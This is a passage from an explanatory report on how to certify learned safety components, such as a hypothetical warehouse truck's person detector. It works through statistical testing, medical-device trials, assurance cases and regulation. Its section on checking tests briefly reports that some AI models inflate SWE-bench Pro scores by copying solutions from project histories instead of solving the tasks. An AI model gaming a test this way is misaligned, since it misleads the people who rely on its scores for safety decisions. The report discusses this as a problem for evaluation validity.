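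| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The rounded figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Chance could have affected so small a count, but the 95% interval for a count of 3 extends only to about 9. Even 9 serious crashes would be about 85% fewer than the benchmark predicts.

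Waymo says it has driven too few miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it combines them with serious injuries. The RAND figure of 275 million miles requires a record without any deaths, and it uses a national rate that includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Waymo is close to proving its cars cause fewer deaths.

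*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the general result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own figure.

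The size of the benefit depends on what researchers count and where. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures don't contradict each other because they cover different periods and outcomes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo's results also vary by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones.

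The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes a report by Impact NYC that compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers. The report found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller rejects the finding. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

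Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most other companies. IIHS notes that operators have to report crashes but not miles, and that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. The comparison covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do.

The fleet data have two further weaknesses as evidence for certification. Waymo pools the miles of many software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. To get a bound for the newest release, a certifying body would have to start counting from zero or assume that the release is at least as good as its predecessors. The data also come from cities with little or no snow, so they don't support a claim about winter driving elsewhere.

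Most importantly for approval before deployment, the evidence came from deployment. Before a release carries passengers, Waymo completes a separate safety case to decide whether it is safe enough, and it uses the crash data afterwards to check that process. The truck manufacturer can't wait for 271 million miles either, so it needs a way to support a stronger claim with a smaller test.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

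Bayesian inference combines test results with what an assessor believed before the test. The starting belief matters a great deal when failures are rare. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n successes without a failure, the chance of another n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For a component that has passed 30,000 demands, the chance of passing the next 30,000 would be only about one half.

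An assessor who has seen good records of the component's development may reasonably start with more confidence in it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor express that confidence in one or two statements, without having to invent a whole probability distribution. It then uses the least favourable distribution that fits those statements.

Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the component's failure probability is at most ε, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit p. The least favourable case is that a good component is only just good enough, at ε, and a bad one is just above p, where it is hardest to detect. After n successes, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the limit is at least

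θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows how many failure-free demands would bring this confidence to 95% for a limit of 1 in 10,000, if ε is 1 in 100,000.

| Belief before the test (θ) | Demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident can skip more than two thirds of the test. One who starts at 95% needs no test, which shows how much the conclusion can depend on the initial assumption. One who starts at 50% needs slightly more test demands than the ordinary bound requires.

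Ideally, θ would come from experience, such as the share of similarly developed components that later proved this reliable. Nobody has such a record for learned components in aviation, and other industries may not have one either, so θ is largely a judgement. The certifying body should make that judgement itself, before the test, and check how the result changes if θ is lower.

A related method starts from an earlier version of the same product. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021, City Research Online) study conservative bounds that use a claim of improved reliability. This could help with successive software releases, but the assessor would have to justify the claim for each retrained component.

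### Importance sampling in simulation

A laboratory can also test the dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each simulated failure receives a weight equal to the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the test:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) · Σ (share in use / share in test), summed over the failures

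In an invented example, half-hidden people make up 1% of the truck's encounters but 50% of 10,000 simulated ones. B misses ten of the half-hidden people and nobody else. Each miss is weighted by the ratio of those two shares, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated probability of a miss per encounter is 10 × 0.02/10,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about 100 half-hidden people in 10,000 encounters, and probably no misses.

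The bound is much weaker than the estimate's apparent precision suggests. B passed 5,000 simulated encounters with people in plain view, which shows only that its failure probability in such encounters is below about 6 in 10,000. Because 99% of real encounters are of this kind, the laboratory can't claim an overall failure probability much below 6 in 10,000. It can claim something closer to 2 in 100,000 only if it has other grounds for believing that B almost never misses people in plain view.

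Importance sampling helps when testers know which situations cause failures. It also requires reliable estimates of how often each situation occurs, and a simulator in which the component fails as it would in reality. A network may perform better on clean simulated images than on images from a dusty lens, or it may perform worse on simulated images because it was trained on photographs.

Waymo's simulations show another limitation of choosing dangerous scenes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are useful evidence about the situations in which human drivers kill each other, but they can't show how often the system would cause a crash that no human driver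 would have had, because the simulations only included crashes that human drivers did have.

### Adding up small regions of the input space

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the operational profile with tests of robustness. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often the component is wrong within each, and add up the results:

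failure probability ≈ Σ (probability of region i × estimated error rate in region i)

The method gives the probability that the component misclassifies one randomly drawn input. It works on trained components of any model type, so it suits all three of the truck's candidates.

Testers could estimate the error rate in one region by generating 1,000 slightly altered copies of a labelled image of a worker. If B misses the worker in three of them, the estimate is 0.3%. The next table adds up three invented groups of regions.

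| Regions | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit, person in plain view | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Dim, person in plain view | 9% | 0.3% | 0.027% |
| Person half hidden | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.086% |

More than half of the failures come from 1% of use, so the supplier can see where an improvement would matter most.

The method gets more evidence from each labelled image because the altered copies need no new labels. This is valid only if the correct answer is the same throughout the region, so Dong and colleagues limit the size of the regions based on the distance between inputs with different labels. They also prefer an error rate to the yes-or-no answer of a formal proof. They argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so a certifier needs to know what share of the altered inputs cause errors, and that proving there are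 none is rarely possible.

Its other assumptions are harder to satisfy for camera images. Someone has to estimate the probability of every region, but there are so many possible images that testers can examine only a tiny share of the regions and have to assume something about the rest. Testers also learn little from the altered copies about larger changes, such as a worker turning round, and formal proofs about small changes have the same limitation. Dong and colleagues tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and extended their earlier model partly to make it practical for larger problems.

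### Separate estimates for separate situations

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) use larger divisions that people can name, such as rain at night. They object to the common practice of pooling all field data into a single failure probability, because a camera system may work well in clear weather and badly in heavy rain. They estimate the failure probability separately for each situation, then weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

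The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs on a real vehicle but has no influence on it. For each situation, CUBICS records not only successes and failures but also how much uncertainty remains. With N observations and two possible outcomes, the uncertainty is normally

u = 2 / (N + 2)

The uncertainty u is 1 with no observations and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. CUBICS divides u between success and failure according to a base rate, which an assessor with no other information could set at 50%.

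Suppose the truck's component succeeds in all 9,998 encounters on dry floors and all 8 on wet ones, but wet floors will account for 5% of its use (invented figures). On dry floors u is 0.0002 and the expected failure probability is 0.01%. On wet floors u is 0.2 and the expected failure probability is 10%. The weighted total is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.5%

Pooling the same 10,006 successes would give about 0.01%. The difference comes entirely from the lack of evidence about wet floors, and the manufacturer can reduce it by collecting more data on wet floors instead of dry ones.

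CUBICS also accounts for uncertainty about which situation the component was in. If the vehicle's sensors indicate a 70% chance that the floor was wet, the method assigns 70% of the observation to wet floors and 30% to dry ones. Herd and colleagues applied the method first to artificial data with known failure rates and then to an object detector trained on driving images. They used the detector's results for detecting people to show weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled estimate hides.

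The main assumption is that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation. If B does well on wet concrete but badly on wet steel, "wet floor" is too broad. Narrower situations fix this but need more data. Three conditions with two values each give eight situations, and showing a limit of 1 in 10,000 in each would take about 240,000 failure-free demands in total. A manufacturer could accept a looser limit for rare situations, since they add little to the overall failure probability, but the few people who meet the truck in those situations would be less protected. A situation that nobody has named has no estimate of its own, and its failures may be counted under another situation.

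Herd and colleagues evaluated individual components only, and left combining them into a claim about a whole system for later work.

### A commercial offer of statistical evidence

Statistical testing that doesn't depend on model family is also becoming a commercial service. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose software tests AI systems without access to their internal parameters or training data. QuantPi's results come with confidence limits, and TÜV SÜD intends to use them as evidence when it assesses products under the EU's AI Act and its new Machinery Regulation. The partnership initially focuses on robots, autonomous machines and regulated industrial uses, so it is relevant to products like the hypothetical truck.

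QuantPi's chief executive says a notified body (an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law) has formally recognised the company's evidence. The announcement is the two companies' own press release and contains no test results, so it is evidence of demand for such a service but not of how well this one works.

QuantPi can calculate a confidence limit without seeing inside a component, but the limit's reliability depends on the quality of the sample, and an assessor has to check the supplier's records to see whether any test scenes were used in training. The companies say that the environments where such machines operate are difficult to model and test in full. Before relying on a reported limit, the truck's manufacturer should find out whether the testers counted frames or encounters, how many warehouses the scenes came from, and who estimated how often each kind of scene occurs.

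## A certification procedure for any model family

To decide whether to certify a component, the certifying body needs an estimate of how often the component fails. It also has to decide which failures matter, how many it can tolerate and what should happen when the software changes. It should make most of these decisions before anyone sees a test result. The following procedure puts them in order, with the hypothetical truck as the example.

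1. The manufacturer states the intended function and the operating domain. The component must warn the driver of a person in the path, early enough to stop, in lit indoor halls with dry floors at up to 10 km/h.
2. Engineers analyse the hazards. The warning may fail to come, come too late, or come so often without cause that drivers ignore it.
3. They derive the component's requirement from the risk that is tolerable for the whole truck.
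4. The certifying body fixes the metrics, the thresholds and the rule for passing.
5. An independent laboratory collects and labels the test scenes, and seals them so that no supplier sees them.
6. The supplier freezes the exact configuration: the camera, the software that prepares the images, the component itself and its settings.
7. The laboratory runs the test and reports every result.
8. The manufacturer argues in an assurance case that the results and the other evidence show the truck to be acceptably safe.
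9. The certifying body refuses the component or approves it with limits, for that use, domain and configuration.
10. The manufacturer monitors the component in service and has it retested after changes.

A, B and C all go through the same steps, although their suppliers submit different records.

Hazard analysis has to distinguish between failures that look the same but have different causes. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies an aircraft braking system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The alert system can be switched on and free of faults and still give no alert because the network fails to detect a sign. Pai therefore corrects an earlier analysis that had treated a missing alert as a breakdown of the alert system. Similarly, a self-test on the truck would detect a dead camera but not a failure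 to detect a worker.

### How reliable the truck's component has to be

Suppose everyone agrees to tolerate one harmful collision per million hours of operation. A person gets into a dangerous position in front of the truck 0.1 times an hour, and a driver who receives no warning fails to compensate once in 100 such encounters (all figures are invented). The three numbers are related as follows:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × miss probability × driver's failure probability

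0.000001 = 0.1 × miss probability × 0.01

The component's allowed miss probability is therefore 0.001, or 1 encounter in 1,000. Under the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

The result depends as much on the assumptions as on the tolerable risk, as the next table shows.

| Assumption changed | The component may miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 encounter in 1,000 |
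| The driver fails to compensate once in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| There is one dangerous encounter an hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half the tolerable collisions are reserved for other causes, such as brake failure | 1 in 2,000 |

The last row is usually the realistic one, since a truck can hit people for reasons that have nothing to do with its camera.

Aircraft engineers divide up the tolerable risk with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard. Pai's example starts with a limit of one alert malfunction per 1,000 flight hours and arrives at a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations for the learned component. The starting limit is fairly loose because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, with the system only as a backup.

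Aviation engineers have traditionally set such numerical targets only for hardware, and have relied on a rigorous development process to keep errors out of software. Pai expects that the rules will require numerical targets for learned components too.

### Why frame results don't give encounter results

The truck's requirement counts encounters, but a supplier may report misses per frame. Suppose candidate B misses the person in 2% of frames, the truck has five frames in which a warning would still be early enough, and it warns if B detects the person in any of them (invented figures). If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all five is

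0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

or 3.2 in a billion, about 300,000 times better than the requirement. If the errors coincide, so that B misses either all five frames or none, it misses 2% of encounters, which is 20 times worse than the requirement. The frame result is the same in both cases.

Real components usually fall somewhere in between, but a component can fail even if its misses only occasionally coincide. For example, a worker in a dark jacket in front of a dark shelf looks much the same in all five frames. If B misses every frame in 1 encounter in 500 for reasons like this, it exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 however well it does in the others.

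Pai's aircraft system has a stricter rule for giving an alert, which helps to suppress false ones. It looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign only if the network has detected it in at least six. It therefore fails when the network misses seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the errors are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12

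where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This meets the limit of 2 in 10,000 as long as p is no more than about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000. A network that overlooks a sign in every tenth image could thus be part of a system that overlooks one sign in 20,000. If its errors coincided, the same network would overlook one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

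Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. The formula is used only to set the requirements, and engineers have to verify them on data that preserve this dependence. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and the worst case. That argument fails for the per-image limit on its own, since a network can satisfy it while missing all 12 images of every tenth sign. A separate requirement in Pai's list protects the aircraft by limiting missed signs per taxi operation.

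Testing that limit directly need not take much more data. Pai calculates that estimating the miss rate per image closely enough, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, takes at least 26,393 independent images, which would have to come from almost as many approaches. At the same confidence level, about 34,500 taxi operations without a miss would establish that limit. For the truck, the supplier can use a frame-level target while developing the network, but the certifying body should count encounters.

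Pai's requirements are too optimistic, as Pai points out, because they don't yet cover false detections. Under them, the six-out-of-twelve rule counts as part of the component, like candidate C's checking module.

### A trial with thresholds set in advance

IDx-DR, a medical device, has already gone through most of the ten steps. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

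Before the trial, the researchers set endpoints that they expected the device to exceed and lower thresholds that the trial had to rule out statistically. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall.

| | Value to rule out | Endpoint | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The device passed, but the table shows why the rule for passing needs as much care as the threshold. The trial makes a sensitivity below 75% very unlikely but doesn't rule out 82%, which is below the endpoint. If the truck's limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters is a real limit, the whole confidence interval for its miss rate has to lie below it, not just the best estimate.

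IDx could not adjust its device during the trial. An outside company locked the system, held the images and results in escrow, and did all maintenance until the data were final. The specialists who supplied the reference labels never saw the device's output, and nobody analysed the results part-way through. The researchers recruited extra high-risk patients to obtain enough cases of disease, and they corrected the specificity for this using a method chosen beforehand.

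Missing cases can also change a result. Forty participants had no complete reference label. Even if the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the value to rule out. In another 33 cases the device output was that the images were too poor to assess, and ten of those people had the disease. The researchers left those ten out of the sensitivity figure, but counting them as misses would give 173 detections among 208 people with the disease, or 83%. A certifying body should decide before the test how it will count such abstentions.

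A laboratory result would have greatly understated how many cases IDx-DR missed in the trial. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, missing 3% of cases, while the device missed about 13% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the difference. The trial's reference labels came from better photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the device's own. Ordinary clinic staff with four hours of training took the device's pictures, and the patients were less selected.

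The researchers scored only the device's final output, so the trial did not depend on how the device works. This helped because the device does not fit neatly into any single model family. It uses several neural networks that each detect one kind of damage, an older technique that detects tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and a separately trained program that combines their findings.

### Freezing the whole configuration

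For many AI models it is harder to say what has to be frozen. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% in a second set of runs that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes.

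The difference came from the harness, the program that presents the test to the model and carries information from one step to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model keeps, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none, according to TNW. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

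Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% on the Standard harness. Both scores can be correct because they come from different configurations. The higher score is more useful to someone who will use Astra with the adapter, but a tester comparing models needs to run them on the same harness. News outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

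The truck also has the equivalent of a harness. B's miss rate may depend on how a small program crops and resizes the camera image, or on how many earlier frames the truck keeps in memory. If the manufacturer changes that program after the test, the certificate no longer describes the product, even though B's weights haven't changed.

Sometimes the manufacturer can't freeze the configuration. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications rely on models owned by other companies, which may update them without notice. If a supplier offered the truck manufacturer a general-purpose model of this kind, the certifying body should insist on a fixed version and refuse the component if the supplier can't guarantee one.

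### Checking the test itself

Freezing the component is of little use if the test is faulty. The benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro give a model problems from real software projects and use automated checks to decide whether it solved them. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of growing contamination and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). After later auditing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* puts the public set at 731 tasks, so about 220 would be broken.

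According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict and others are vague or misleading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit that found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable, for example because some automated checks require the exact names that the original programmers used. The two figures may differ partly because "unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken".

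These faults make good models score too low. Other faults let some models score too high by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks. Adding a few points to a SWE-bench Pro score therefore can't correct it. OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

Sealing the test data makes this kind of fault harder to find, because outsiders can't check the data as a forum user checked SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports the best scores only on task sets that it doesn't fully publish, much as NIST withholds its photographs. For the truck, the certifying body could have a second laboratory, bound to secrecy, review a random sample of scenes and labels before the test. The certifying body could decide in advance how many faulty ones it will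 accept. If a fault is found afterwards, the first laboratory should correct it for all three candidates and publish the results with and without the correction.

### Can an assurance case justify anything?

Lee and colleagues describe an assurance case (they use the older term "safety case") as having three kinds of element. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the truck, the main claim would be that it causes no more than one harmful collision per million hours in its operating domain. Supporting it takes at least four smaller claims:

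- The component misses no more than 1 encounter in 1,000.
- Drivers compensate for 99 misses out of 100.
- Dangerous encounters occur no more than 0.1 times an hour.
- The test scenes resemble the halls where customers will use the truck.

The multiplication used to derive the requirement connects the first three claims. The laboratory's test provides evidence only for the first claim, so the manufacturer needs trials with drivers and observations in warehouses for the others.

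Critics object that people can use an assurance case to rationalise a decision they have already made. The manufacturer writes the case and wants approval, so it will look for evidence in favour. In a well-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that this assumption had undermined the safety case.

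The order of the ten steps limits this freedom. If IDx-DR had detected only 70% of cases, no later argument could have changed the thresholds, and IDx could not have removed unfavorable results because it didn't hold them. The certifying body should likewise refuse a component of the truck that misses its threshold, however persuasive the rest of the case.

The assumptions could still be adjusted to get a model approved. Suppose B misses 1 encounter in 500, twice the limit. A manufacturer that wanted B approved could argue that drivers fail to compensate only once in 200 misses, not once in 100, and the calculated risk would again meet the target. The certifying body can prevent this by fixing the assumptions on the same day as the thresholds and asking where each one came from. It can also pay someone outside the company to argue that the truck is unsafe. Lee and colleagues suggest that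 government bodies or accredited third parties check each case for completeness and for the authenticity of its evidence.

None of this helps with a hazard that neither side has thought of, such as the worker on the floor. But approving the truck on its test results alone would rest on the same assumptions about drivers and warehouses, without anyone having written them down. The objection is a good reason to control who judges an assurance case and when its terms are fixed, but not to do without one.

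### Approval for a stated use

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for health care providers to detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. In its order, the FDA placed the device in class II (moderate risk) and matched each risk it had identified with measures to reduce it. For instance, it listed clinical testing and software verification as measures against false positives that lead to unnecessary procedures. The regulation for devices of this type, which Innolitics reproduces, requires the manufacturer to base its software verification and validation on a comprehensive hazard analysis.

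A German study shows how much can change outside a trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the device on 875 hospital patients aged 8 to 92, some of whom had already been treated for retinopathy. The examiners gave no drops to widen the pupils and did not retake pictures that the device rejected. In the American trial, staff could retake pictures, and 23.6% of participants needed the drops.

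The examiners could not obtain images for 10.5% of the German patients, and the device rejected the images of another 26.1%. More than a third of patients received no result, compared with about 4% in the trial. Among patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm, only 32% received a result. The examiners also used a second camera model for some patients and obtained no images for 40% of them, though they may have used it on more difficult cases.

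When the device gave a result, it overstated the severity in 41% of patients and understated it in 4.8%, and it found 94.4% of severe cases. So the study doesn't contradict the trial. It tested a different population and procedure, with partly different equipment, and the most obvious effect was on how often the device gave a result.

A limit printed in a manual protects people only if users follow it. The manufacturer could build some limits into the truck. For example, a light sensor could alert the driver that the warning system is off whenever the hall is darker than 100 lux (an invented value), but no simple sensor can check whether the people in the hall are standing or lying down.

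### Updates and monitoring

Certifying only a frozen configuration makes improvement burdensome if every new version needs a new application. IDx-DR's manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, had to go back to the regulator for a later version, as the FDA's *510(k) Summary K213037* (2022) records. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can now submit a plan with the device that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Some modifications still require one, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

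A plan for the truck might let the supplier retrain B with images from new warehouses if each version passes a fresh sealed test at the same threshold and the supplier reports any failed attempts. Connecting B to the brakes would fall outside the plan because it would change B's intended function and introduce new hazards, such as a sudden stop that throws the load forward.

The FDA is considering a larger change for devices based on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring later. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)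 reports that manufacturers may also have to monitor the general-purpose model a device is built on. The discussion paper sets no policy, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October.

That exchange is reasonable only if monitoring can reveal a problem before it hurts many people, and whether it can depends on what the manufacturer counts. As an example, we can apply the invented rates above to a fleet of 500 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year, or a million hours a year in total.

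| In one year | Component meets its limit | Miss rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Missed encounters | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful collisions | 1 | 2 |

Two collisions instead of one could easily be chance, but 200 misses instead of 100 could not. The manufacturer should therefore look for misses, for example by saving the video whenever a driver brakes hard without a warning. This won't find encounters that both the system and the driver missed, so the manufacturer should also review a random sample of ordinary footage.

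### The law and standards in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify what level is appropriate, but it directs the European Commission to work with organisations such as measurement institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider still has to derive its own threshold from the risk, as in the calculation for the truck.

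The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Besides postponing the Act's high-risk rules, the Omnibus removed machinery, including industrial trucks, and its AI safety components from their direct scope. The stated aim was to spare manufacturers overlapping rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

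In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation opposes the change. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes and keeps no record that would show why. The confederation argues that the Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain. The article is a campaigning piece and doesn't show that machines have become more dangerous, but it does identify a practical problem: the forklift's manufacturer has to design a product now for requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

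ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 22440, a series on functional safety and AI systems with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which described the problem without setting requirements. The series covers what engineers must do when a safety function depends on AI, while the European drafts on computer vision cover how assessors should measure performance on a task.

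## Measuring a person and a component together

The calculation of the truck's miss limit assumed that drivers compensate for 99 out of 100 missing warnings. To check this, the manufacturer has to measure joint performance, which is the outcome that a person and a component achieve together. For the hypothetical truck, the outcome is whether it stops before it reaches someone.

### How the better component can make the worse pair

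Suppose B detects 98% of the people in the truck's path and A detects 95%, as in the laboratory's invented test. B also raises more false alarms. After a few weeks, B's drivers act on only 90% of its correct warnings, while A's drivers act on 98% (also invented). The share of people for whom a warning makes the driver brake is then

B: 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%

A: 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%

| Out of 1,000 people in the path | A | B |
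|---|---|---|
| Component gives no warning | 50 | 20 |
| Component warns, driver does not act | 19 | 98 |
| Warning makes the driver brake | 931 | 882 |

B has the better detector, but its detector and drivers perform worse together than A's. B would match A only if its drivers acted on 95% of its warnings. Drivers will also notice some of the remaining people on their own, which raises both totals, but A stays ahead if both groups notice a similar share.

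Accuracy, trust and satisfaction are easier to measure than joint performance, but none of them can replace it. Accuracy in the laboratory would favour B here. Drivers might be most satisfied with a component that never disturbed them, even if it never disturbed them because it didn't work. Trust is an attitude, and people don't always act on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system had a correlation of only 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, and explained about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

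### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Reliance is what people do with a component's output, whatever they feel about it. It is appropriate when they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. An assessor needs a separate rate for each:

acceptance of correct outputs = correct outputs followed / all correct outputs

rejection of wrong outputs = wrong outputs overruled / all wrong outputs

On the truck, the buzzer's silence also counts as an output, so a driver who brakes for a worker when the buzzer stays silent has rejected a wrong output. If a driver instead obeys the buzzer and never looks up, they accept 100% of correct outputs and reject none of the wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the component is right 97% of the time. That driver also does the right thing 97% of the time, so a single average would hide their failure to catch any of the component's errors.

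These rates can't show whether the output changed anything, because a person who follows correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before they show the advice and another one afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates based on this procedure:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
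- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety officer reviews recorded scenes with B's help. In 60 scenes the officer is wrong at first and B is right, and the officer switches to B's answer in 45. In 40 others the officer is right at first and B is wrong, and the officer keeps the original answer in 16. Relative AI reliance is 75% and relative self-reliance is 40%, so the officer defers to B too easily.

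The two rates can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case. But they lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI's advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

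Appropriate reliance may improve modestly overall without people getting better at rejecting wrong advice. In two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. Yet participants overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments of this kind and found little agreement on which metrics to use. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Twenty had people decide before seeing the advice. A truck driver can't do that because the warning arrives while the driver is still looking, so an assessor has to use the simpler pair of rates for the truck.

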